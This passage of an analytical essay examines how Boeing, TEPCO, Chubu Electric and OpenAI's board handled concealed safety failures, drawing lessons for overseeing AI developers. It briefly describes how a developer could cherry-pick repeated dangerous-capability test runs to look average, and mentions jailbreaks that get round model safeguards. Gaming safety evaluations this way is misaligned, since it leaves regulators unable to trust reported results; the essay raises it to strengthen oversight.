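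Prosecutors based the fine on what Boeing saved by avoiding simulator training, which it had estimated would cost it $243.6 million. Federal sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of one to two times that amount. Prosecutors chose the bottom of the range, so the fine only took back Boeing's savings. Even a fine at the top of the range would deter a company that weighs the expected fine against the gain only if the chance of detection were above 50%. The calculation also left out any extra planes that Boeing sold because the training was cheap. A fine based on losses would have been much larger, since the airlines' compensation alone was more than seven times Boeing's savings.

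The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each* puts Boeing's losses from the crashes and the grounding that followed at more than $20 billion. The two criminal penalties together come to about 2.4% of that. But Boeing would have borne most of these losses even if its staff had made an honest mistake. An employee who hides a fault he believes to be harmless doesn't expect a crash, so the cost of one will hardly deter him.

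Prosecutors gave Boeing no self-reporting credit, and only partial credit for cooperation, because its conduct had frustrated their investigation for the first six months. They nevertheless let Boeing report on its own progress instead of requiring an independent monitor. Their reasons included that only two employees had deceived the FAA, that senior management had not helped them, and that others at Boeing had told the airworthiness group the truth. This was a generous view of the deception, which served one of the programme's main commercial aims.

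### The breach

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to expire, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that factory workers had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that secure it. Boeing had no record of the removal. Before the blowout, prosecutors had seemed likely to drop the fraud charge permanently, according to Fortune (2024). On 14 May, they told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement.

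Their formal finding, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), covers the same kind of failure but does not mention the door plug. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing found in its own risk assessments that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver unairworthy planes. Senior executives gave higher priority to moving planes through the factories. Workers repeatedly removed parts without recording it, and Boeing received hundreds of internal reports about mechanics and inspectors breaking the rules for stamping work as complete. Boeing relied on those records when it certified to the FAA that each plane was fit to fly.

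Prosecutors found that Boeing's controls against fraud did not cover its factories well enough, but they did not accuse it of a second conspiracy. They acknowledged that it had improved elsewhere, for instance by training staff to be open with regulators. Still, Boeing had been receiving the warnings throughout the agreement, and prosecutors declared a breach only after a panel had come off a plane full of passengers. A monitor with access to the factories might have read the same reports years earlier, though it might also have missed them if it had treated fraud as a legal matter and left manufacturing problems to the engineers.

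### From a guilty plea to no prosecution

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud conspiracy. It would pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). Judge O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting that it gave the court too small a role in choosing and supervising the monitor and made diversity a consideration in the choice.

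In May 2025, under a new administration, the department offered Boeing a more lenient agreement. It dropped the guilty plea and replaced the monitor with a consultant, but kept the same fine and spending requirement. It also added a $444.5 million fund for families. Boeing had to spend the required $455 million on itself, and everything it had spent since July 2024 counted towards that sum. Including the 2021 payment, the fine totalled $487.2 million, the maximum for the original offence. Boeing had already faced that maximum in 2021, so breaking the 2021 agreement did not expose it to a larger fine.

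Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, leaving the government with nothing. They also cited the company's improved compliance programme and closer FAA supervision. Boeing's lawyer later told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reported.

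Other families wanted a trial in open court, and at a hearing in September 2025 some asked for a special prosecutor, according to Fortune (2025). They had distrusted the department since 2021, when it negotiated the first settlement without telling them. O'Connor ruled in 2022 that this broke the law on victims' rights. The families also thought the settlements left out too much. Their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) added their own evidence to the 55 facts that Boeing and the prosecutors had agreed on.

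O'Connor accepted much of their case but dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025) quotes his order at length. He called the supposed risk of acquittal "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He also doubted that the company would fix a dangerous culture by "retaining a consultant of its own choosing". But he concluded that a judge could not refuse a dismissal merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. Refusing would have achieved little, since the prosecutors had committed not to pursue the charge even if he denied their request.

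On the evidence, O'Connor's argument seems stronger. In 2021 Boeing had promised not to dispute the facts if the case went to trial, and had agreed that prosecutors could use its admissions against it. The department's caution may partly reflect an earlier trial in the same court, where a jury acquitted one of the two pilots, but that pilot, unlike Boeing, had not signed a confession.

The families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. According to the department's case history, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the appeals court held that any challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended it. The court also held that the victims' rights law gave it no power to review the substance of the dismissal. In 2023 the same court had called the families' challenge to the agreement premature. In May 2026 it refused to rehear the case. Payments from the new fund were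 then about to start, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*. Together the two funds provide about $2.7 million for each person who died.

### Do these agreements prevent repeat offences?

Boeing broke its 2021 agreement and got a second one instead of a trial. It already had a 1989 criminal conviction over confidential military planning documents and a 2006 non-prosecution agreement over procurement fraud. Boeing is very large and different people committed these offences, but the record gives little reason to think that each settlement made the next offence less likely.

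The figures on other companies show what prosecutors do more clearly than whether it works. *Too Big to Jail* (2014), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, examined 255 US deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2012 and found that about a quarter required a monitor. His *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) extended the count to 306 agreements and found that prosecutors had charged individual employees in only 34% of the cases, so they usually did not follow Coffee's advice to pursue employees along with the company.

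Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said in October 2021 that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the Justice Department before. This is the share of cases that involve repeat offenders, not the share of settling companies that go on to offend again. It also doesn't show whether companies would have done better after a conviction. A fair test would compare similar companies that prosecutors treated differently, but such companies are hard to find because prosecutors impose monitors on companies whose controls they distrust. Companies with monitors could therefore reoffend more often than others even if every monitor helped. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the department had no measures of whether its agreements worked.

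*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of earlier studies on corporate deterrence and found mixed effects for single measures such as punishment alone. Combinations of measures did better, and regular inspections with some cooperation or education looked promising. Many of these studies concern pollution and workplace safety, where an inspector can see the violation more easily than what a technical pilot had left out of an email.

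### Grounding, the production cap and new leaders

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and US airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. Boeing had to make MCAS less powerful and have it read two sensors instead of one. As with Cruise's permit, the restriction forced a technical correction that a fine could not have. But the grounding came late, because the MAX kept flying for more than four months after the first crash, which was when the training group learned what MCAS could do.

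After the door-plug failure, the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 planes a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after inspecting the production lines (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), the company passed the review for making 47 planes a month and expected to reach that rate within a couple of months. An FAA spokesperson told AviationPros that the agency supported the increase.

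The cap lasted because the FAA could relax it in steps. Boeing could build more planes only if inspectors were satisfied with what they saw in the factory, so managers who wanted to raise output had a reason to fix quality problems they had earlier given lower priority. The cap's cost to Boeing is less clear, because investigations and an almost eight-week machinists' strike pushed output well below 38 a month during 2024 anyway. The cap was also a response to poor manufacturing. It would not have uncovered the MCAS deception, because the factory built the plane as designed and the regulator had the wrong description of the design.

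The FAA dealt more directly with that problem by relying less on Boeing's word. When it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the plane, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. The review had taken almost a decade. This kind of checking delays the company and requires a great deal of expert labour from the regulator, but it raises the chance of detection, which a larger fine does not.

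Changing the chief executive helped less than one might have hoped. Boeing's board forced out Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, and he left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. His successor, David Calhoun, had sat on the board since 2009. Prosecutors counted the changes in leadership in Boeing's favour in 2021, yet the failures they later called a breach happened mostly under Calhoun. Kelly Ortberg, an outsider, replaced him in August 2024. Quality appears to have improved since then, but the production cap and closer inspections were already in place when Ortberg took over, so it is hard to tell how much he contributed.

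In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and Muilenburg $1 million, to settle SEC charges that they misled investors after the crashes. Neither admitted or denied the charges. Boeing's payment was nearly as large as the one it had first made for deceiving the FAA. Investors have also sued over the alleged concealment, but a federal appeals court has ruled that the lower court should not have let them sue as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

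Prosecutors tried only one employee, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him of wire fraud. The verdict does not contradict Boeing's confession, because the company's admissions were not binding on Forkner and he faced a different charge. However, no individual has been convicted for the conspiracy that Boeing admitted.

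### Can a country punish a company it depends on?

Boeing is one of two companies that make most of the world's large airliners, and was the second-biggest US defence contractor when it settled in 2021, according to NPR's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 Billion Over 737 Max Fraud* (2021). The government also has an interest in its sales. Barchart reported that China committed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft during President Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026. A common view is that a government cannot risk punishing such a company so heavily that it fails, and that the company knows this.

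Neither settlement lists Boeing's importance among the prosecutors' reasons for leniency, but it may still have influenced them, since they would have little to gain from writing it down. But Boeing survived its 1989 conviction and remained a major defence contractor, and its willingness to plead guilty again in 2024 suggests that it expected to survive another. Convictions do not usually destroy other large companies either. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) found no publicly traded US company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. This weakens the argument that prosecutors must avoid convictions, though it does not show that convictions are harmless, because prosecutors may have spared the companies most likely to collapse.

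No authority seriously threatened to shut Boeing down, and such a threat would not have been believable. But the FAA stopped airlines from flying the 737 MAX, the company's best-selling plane, for 20 months, which cost Boeing far more than any fine. The FAA could do this because the order covered only one model, so airlines kept flying older 737s and Boeing's defence business continued. A country can therefore impose heavy losses on a company it depends on if it can separate the dangerous product from the rest of the business.

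An AI developer would have less of this protection if its customers could switch to a rival quickly. An airline may wait years for a different jet, while a business can often switch to another AI model far sooner, unless only one developer offers what it needs. A regulator could also suspend the affected model and let customers go back to an older one. That would be of little use if the developer had hidden that all its models had the same failure, because customers would have no safe version to return to.

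## TEPCO: resignations and reactor shutdowns after falsified inspections

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest utility, hid cracks in its nuclear reactors and falsified inspection records for years before the regulator made this public in August 2002. The chairman and president resigned within days, and in 2003 all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were idle at once. Staff had falsified records at all three of TEPCO's nuclear plants, so the shutdowns reached further than the FAA's grounding of one Boeing model, which let airlines keep flying others. Later admissions by TEPCO and by Chubu Electric, another Japanese utility, provide some evidence on whether replacing leaders ends concealment.

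### What the staff hid

Most of the hidden cracks were in core shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround the fuel and guide cooling water through it. Staff found them during TEPCO's voluntary inspections, some of which were carried out with contractors from General Electric (GE). TEPCO's own list, *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*, describes how staff hid the cracks from the government. They often recorded cracks in the English version of a report and left them out of the Japanese one. In 1993, they repaired a cracked spray pipe at the Fukushima Daiichi plant with four clamps, then painted the clamps black to hide them. When inspectors came to the plant in 1998 after an anonymous tip, staff deleted descriptions of cracks from a report.

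The regulator examined 29 suspected cases, found fault with 16 and found nothing wrong in the other 13, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's summary of the official investigations, *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002). Of the 16, six may have broken rules on technical standards or record-keeping, five involved missing or false reports to the government, and five involved poor practice in voluntary inspections.

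TEPCO's internal investigation found that maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections on schedule and getting reactors back to generating electricity. They came to believe that they did not have to report cracks they thought were harmless. They may often have been right, since the regulator also said that none of the cracks posed an immediate danger. But *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo, points out that the regulator based this on TEPCO's own calculations. The staff under pressure to restart the reactors also decided which cracks mattered, and nobody outside the company could check their judgement.

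### Two years from the tip to the announcement

The New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan's Nuclear Collusion* (2011) identified the informant as Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for GE at Fukushima Daiichi. In July 2000 he wrote to the ministry that then regulated nuclear plants. He said he had been made to sign a report on a 1989 inspection that left out six cracks in a steam dryer, which removes water from steam before it reaches the turbines. He also said the cracks were bad enough that the dryer needed replacing.

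The ministry telephoned TEPCO the next day and asked it to check. TEPCO replied that it could not confirm the problem, and a government inspection that September found nothing either. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported claims that TEPCO had by then destroyed records and repaired the equipment. Letters went back and forth for another year. According to TEPCO's timeline, *Outline of Related Events*, the company took until August 2001 to answer a written request from December 2000.

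The regulator did not decide to ask GE for information until October 2001, 15 months after the tip. The request led GE to tell the regulator in March 2002 that other inspection reports might also have been altered, and to tell TEPCO in May about 24 further suspected cases. The regulator made the affair public on 29 August, almost 26 months after Sugaoka's letter.

By then the agency had also revealed Sugaoka's identity to TEPCO. The Japan Times' *agency named tepco informant* (2002), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that officials sent documents bearing his name and signature to the company in December 2000. Sugaoka had asked in August for his identity to be kept secret, but in November he said that officials could reveal it to those concerned. A review committee set up by the ministry still called it extremely inappropriate to give TEPCO his name, which the inquiry did not necessarily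 need, and private information about him. The exposure reportedly ended his work in the industry.

Officials said they delayed because they needed time to protect the informant and were unsure whether they had the power to investigate. The claim about protecting him is hard to accept, because they had told the company who he was. Their doubt about their powers is more plausible, since many of the records came from voluntary inspections. But the committee concluded that the regulator should have contacted Sugaoka directly and used its legal power to demand reports much earlier.

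This episode made future concealment easier. Informants raise the chance of detection (p in the deterrence inequality). When an agency exposes an informant, p falls for every company the agency regulates, because other potential informants learn what may happen to them. The damage would be worse at an AI developer whose employees were the only witnesses to a failure.

### Five resignations and a one-year shutdown order

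On 2 September 2002, four days after the announcement, TEPCO said that its chairman, president, nuclear vice-president and two senior advisers would resign. The internal investigation was still going on. Two weeks later the company disciplined 35 people in its nuclear business, and the ministry disciplined six of its own officials, including the head of the nuclear safety agency. TEPCO received a stern warning for the 16 cases and had to accept special inspections.

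TEPCO received its heaviest official sanction for a different deception, which it admitted that October. A reactor's containment vessel is meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident, and the one at Fukushima Daiichi's unit 1 was allowed to leak no more than 0.5% a day. During tests in 1991 and 1992, staff pumped compressed air into the vessel to make the leak look smaller. The ministry ordered TEPCO to keep the reactor shut for a year.

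TEPCO escaped prosecution for obstructing the government's inspections because it had kept this secret until the three-year time limit expired. The ministry could still suspend operation, because that power had no time limit. If an AI law sets a time limit for penalties, the limit should therefore run from the day the authorities discover the concealment, so that a developer cannot escape penalties by hiding a failure for long enough.

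The order covered one reactor, but TEPCO also stopped several others with suspected cracks because local communities wanted them shut down, according to ATOMICA's *原子力施設の検査制度の改正（平成15年改正の概要）* (2013), an entry in an online nuclear encyclopedia. In 2003 all 17 of its reactors were temporarily out of service, as Tokyo Progressive recounts. Local consent mattered because the plants also needed it for future projects. The governments of Fukushima and Niigata prefectures withdrew their agreement to a plan to burn plutonium fuel.

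A law that took effect in October 2003 made the voluntary inspections compulsory and raised the maximum company fine for serious violations a hundredfold, to ¥300 million, then under $3 million. Idle reactors cost far more. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026) puts the output of one large TEPCO reactor at about 1.36 million kilowatts, or roughly 33 million kilowatt-hours a day. If replacing each kilowatt-hour with oil or gas power costs an extra ¥5 (an assumed figure), keeping that reactor idle for two days costs more than the maximum fine.

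The chairman and president resigned but received advisory posts at TEPCO, according to *culture of complicity* (2011), a blog post that reprints part of the New York Times article. Other executives accepted demotions and later took jobs at companies that did business with TEPCO. These jobs reduced the penalty, and executives who expect similar treatment have less reason to fear being caught hiding a safety failure.

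### The falsifications that the first review missed

TEPCO's new president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had risen through the company. Under him, TEPCO promised to be more open, strengthen internal audits and end the nuclear division's insularity. Its staff and contractors spent about five months checking nearly eight million pages of inspection records.

In December 2006 the ministry ordered a further check for falsified data, and TEPCO's staff found much that the first review had missed. Dawn's *japan firm admits it falsified data at n plants* reported nearly 200 falsifications at the three nuclear plants between 1977 and 2002, and said TEPCO would probably escape punishment because the time limit had passed. In its 2007 report to the ministry, *検査データの改ざんに係る追加の報告徴収についての報告*, TEPCO grouped its findings from official inspections into eight nuclear cases. The worst case was in 1992, when staff at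 the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant faked a signal that a cooling pump had started during a test of emergency equipment.

The first review had mainly compared documents, so it could not catch a falsehood that appeared in all of them. In the second, TEPCO surveyed about 230 people with inspection experience, held group discussions with about 1,900 plant staff and interviewed about 60 long-serving or retired employees. One said he had already spoken up about a case in 2002, but investigators had found no papers to confirm it. An auditor who reads only an AI developer's test reports could likewise miss a falsehood repeated in all of them.

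TEPCO also checked its thermal and hydroelectric plants. The table shows when the cases in each division occurred, according to TEPCO.

| Timing | Nuclear | Thermal | Hydroelectric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2002 scandal | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Began before, corrected through the reforms | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Began before and continued afterwards | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Began after the scandal | 0 | 3 | 0 |

These figures are about the best available evidence on the effect of the change of leaders. All three divisions had the same new president and the same ethics programme, but the tougher nuclear inspections applied only to the reactors. TEPCO found no nuclear falsification after August 2002, while six cases continued or began in the other two divisions. This suggests that closer inspection did more than new leadership. The evidence is weak, though, because TEPCO investigated itself, the numbers are small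 and the company rated all six later cases as minor. Three thermal cases did stop because of the reforms, although staff had not told headquarters about them.

Employees were also more willing to talk in 2007 than in 2002. TEPCO reported that it had no culture of volunteering such information in 2002, and credited the change partly to its reforms. The new leaders may deserve some of the credit, but the old cases came out only after a ministry order, issued four years after those leaders arrived.

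### Fukushima and the long road to a restart

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The government Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* found that neither TEPCO nor the nuclear safety agency had prepared enough for tsunamis and severe accidents. Neither had an emergency plan for a damaged containment vessel releasing large amounts of radioactive material beyond the plant.

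In 2008 TEPCO's own staff estimated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but the company put off building defences while it sought further study. It gave the regulator the figure only four days before the disaster. Katsumata was by then the company's chairman. A separate parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

None of this shows that the cracks hidden in the 1990s contributed to the meltdowns. The tsunami estimate was also a different kind of failure from the painted clamp, because people could honestly disagree about how reliable the estimate was. But after the 2002 resignations, TEPCO could still postpone an expensive precaution, and its regulator did not press it to act. Both failures depended on the cost of safety work and on how much the regulator knew.

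Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in 2012. In 2021 the NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after security failures that included an employee entering the control room with a colleague's identity card. The ban prevented TEPCO from running the plant. The NRA lifted it in December 2023, after extra inspections and a new assessment of whether TEPCO was fit to operate the plant. The ban was a stronger incentive than a resignation because TEPCO had to satisfy inspectors before it could earn anything from the reactors.

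TEPCO restarted one of them in January 2026, a day late, after checking an alarm that had failed to sound. It soon halted the reactor again when another alarm went off, and began commercial operation on 16 April, about seven weeks late, according to Kyodo News' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. Stopping for an alarm is encouraging from a company whose staff once faked test signals, but it is limited evidence of a changed culture because the regulator was watching closely and had not yet given its final approval.

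### Hamaoka: choosing the average backwards

Chubu Electric had also concealed inspection findings in the earlier period. In 2002 it confirmed that it had given regulators incomplete inspection reports for two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, including one set that omitted eight cracks, as Modern Power Systems' *more utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reported. In January 2026 it acknowledged that the data used to decide how strong an earthquake the same plant must withstand may have been manipulated.

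All the Hamaoka reactors had been offline since 2011, and Chubu needed the NRA's approval to restart two of them. Chubu told the regulator that it simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves and used the one closest to their average. Employees had picked the wave they wanted and then chosen 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

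Suppose many simulations average 1,000 on some scale of shaking. An engineer who wants a weaker earthquake picks one at 800, then 19 more that average about 800. Every simulation is real, and the chosen one is closest to the average of the 20. A regulator who sees only those 20 can't detect the trick. AI developers could do the same with repeated tests of a model's dangerous abilities, so a regulator needs the record of every run, including the discarded ones.

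The regulator had accepted the plant's earthquake standard in September 2023 and learned of the manipulation only in February 2025, from an outside informant. This time it interviewed the informant and questioned Chubu in several meetings, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026). Chubu admitted the misconduct in December 2025, and the public learned of it in January 2026, about 11 months after the tip. The NRA then said it would scrap the review of the two reactors. It handled the case clearly better than the regulator had in 2000, although an informant again found the problem.

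In July 2026 NRA staff said Chubu had overwritten data after their inquiry began. The authority's chairman said, "We suspect there was a cover-up," according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*. He told his staff to find out whether executives were involved.

On 14 September, a committee of outside lawyers reported improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 suspect earthquake assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reported that workers had felt pressure from senior management to manipulate the data. Chubu announced the same day that its president and chairman would step down at the end of the month and that it would withdraw its restart applications. It submitted an improvement plan in November, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over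 Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

### What a new president inherits

The pressure came from different places in the two cases. TEPCO's reports mostly describe a closed nuclear division whose problems were never reported to top management, which fits Coffee's view that senior executives have little influence on corporate crime. If that account is accurate, the executive resignations in 2002 did not remove the people who were hiding cracks. But TEPCO had an obvious interest in giving that account. At Chubu, the lawyers traced the pressure to senior management, so a new president could do more good there by no longer demanding quick approval.

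Even then, the new president inherits the same idle reactors and engineers. Withdrawing the applications probably did more than the resignations to remove the motive for manipulation, because staff no longer had a pending review to get through. If Chubu applies again, it will again benefit from a favourable earthquake estimate. The board can weaken that incentive by protecting managers who report results that delay a restart, and the regulator can make manipulation harder by demanding all the simulations.

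The timing of a removal also matters. TEPCO's leaders left before investigators had established what happened, so the company could show remorse before anyone knew whom to blame. Chubu's president stayed for eight months after the public admission, which kept him answerable while the lawyers worked but also left the company's management in place during an inquiry into destroyed evidence. A regulator dealing with an AI developer should secure test records and access logs on the first day, and decide which leaders must go once it knows who gave the instructions.

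## OpenAI in 2023: a chief executive removed and reinstated

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. The directors who dismissed him said he had not been candid with them. Altman lost his job before the public had heard any accusation against him, whereas TEPCO's leaders resigned after a regulator had published what their staff did. Nobody has established that he or OpenAI concealed a safety failure. The episode does show how hard it can be for a board to remove the head of a frontier developer when the staff want him to stay.

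### Five days in November

The board told Altman on a video call on Friday 17 November that he was being removed. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the board said he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman. It expected him to stay on as OpenAI's president, but he quit that day. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three researchers were also leaving, including the director of research and the head of a team that evaluated risks from AI.

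Over the weekend Murati moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023), and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to join them. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. They included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who was also a director and had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

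On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had removed Altman, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed under a new chairman, the software executive Bret Taylor.

### A board without shareholders

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both. It had six members in November 2023, including Altman and Brockman, so the other four could outvote them.

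Shareholders can normally replace directors who dismiss a chief executive the shareholders like. But a nonprofit has no owners, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained in testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026). Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year but had no vote on its board. The independent directors held no shares in the business, so they would not profit personally from a fast product launch. McCauley testified that the structure was meant to resist investor pressure but depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

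The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but opponents of the dismissal were able to reverse it without going to court. OpenAI depended on its researchers, and on Microsoft for much of its computing power and money, and the board could not order any of them to stay.

### What the directors say they were not told

The most detailed accounts come from Musk v. OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, alleged that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. His lawyers played a recorded deposition in which Toner said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products (Local News Matters, 2026).

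Some of Toner's examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. She said that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without this body's approval, and that she and the other directors had not known beforehand. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one. Toner had also learned of ChatGPT's launch a year earlier from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). In a 2024 podcast, she had made the broader accusation that Altman several times gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes.

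Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that when asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, Altman misled a senior colleague about a safeguard. That is a more serious charge than failing to mention a product launch, and lawyers' records could help confirm or refute it.

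Other complaints had little to do with safety. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. Murati testified that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and another the opposite, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Shivon Zilis, who left the board earlier in 2023, was uneasy about a proposed deal with a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest, although both men had disclosed that interest and did not vote on the deal.

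Altman also had a dispute with Toner. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism that OpenAI's products were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which let users get around a model's safeguards. Toner said Altman objected because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The dispute may have hardened positions, but it can't fully explain the dismissal. Sutskever had reportedly been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*) and had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

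The witnesses testified under penalty of perjury, so their accounts carry more weight than anonymous complaints. But not all of them were disinterested. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Zilis has four children with Musk. Sutskever had more to lose by criticising Altman, since he valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion.

Even if Toner and Murati are right on every point, they do not describe concealment, because Altman would have misled his own directors and a colleague rather than a regulator or the public. The skipped review would count as a safety failure only if OpenAI had promised to carry it out. The harm is indirect, because a misled board cannot correct what the company tells regulators.

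### The law firm's review and Altman's answer

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

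Altman's supporters can fairly cite this finding as evidence that the directors had not uncovered a dangerous product. It is weaker evidence that he told them the truth, because it concerns the directors' reasons, and a director can lose trust in a chief executive over what he says about a safety review without believing that the model is dangerous. WilmerHale also found that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons, so the lawyers accepted that the directors really had concluded that Altman was not candid.

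OpenAI never published the full report, and the summary does not discuss the individual incidents. Cruise, by contrast, filed its lawyers' report with a state regulator, and readers could compare the messages and meeting notes in it with its conclusions. Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary who joined the board after the dismissal, supervised the WilmerHale review. They had reason to want the matter settled, but Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

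The review's criticism of the procedure is convincing. The directors acted quickly and did not warn investors and other important parties, conduct a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns first. A hearing might have cleared up some complaints, and it would have given the board a record of his answers to show the staff.

Altman denied the accusation under oath. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he spoke of misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal". Gold and Delouya reported that when Musk's lawyer raised the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it.

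### A request to remove him that the court never weighed

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from leadership, undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $134 billion, according to *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI over nonprofit claims* (Lyn, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims, so she did not have to decide whether to remove Altman.

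The jury did not clear him either, because it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the remaining questions once they found that the claims had been filed too late. Musk said he would appeal but had not done so when the commentary appeared. His lawyers had asked for a separate final judgment on these claims because the rest of the case was still going on.

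Schizer came closest to addressing the safety question. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. Because he was assuming facts supplied by Musk's lawyer, his testimony helps explain what a board may do but is not evidence of what Altman did. Musk's side also paid him $1,500 an hour.

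### Why the board gave way

The board asked employees to accept a serious accusation without seeing any evidence. Murati and Sutskever had given the board documents, but its public statement contained only the conclusion. Publishing the documents might have exposed both executives, and neither firmly backed the board once the staff rebelled. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Murati privately supported the dismissal while discussing Altman's possible return with him.

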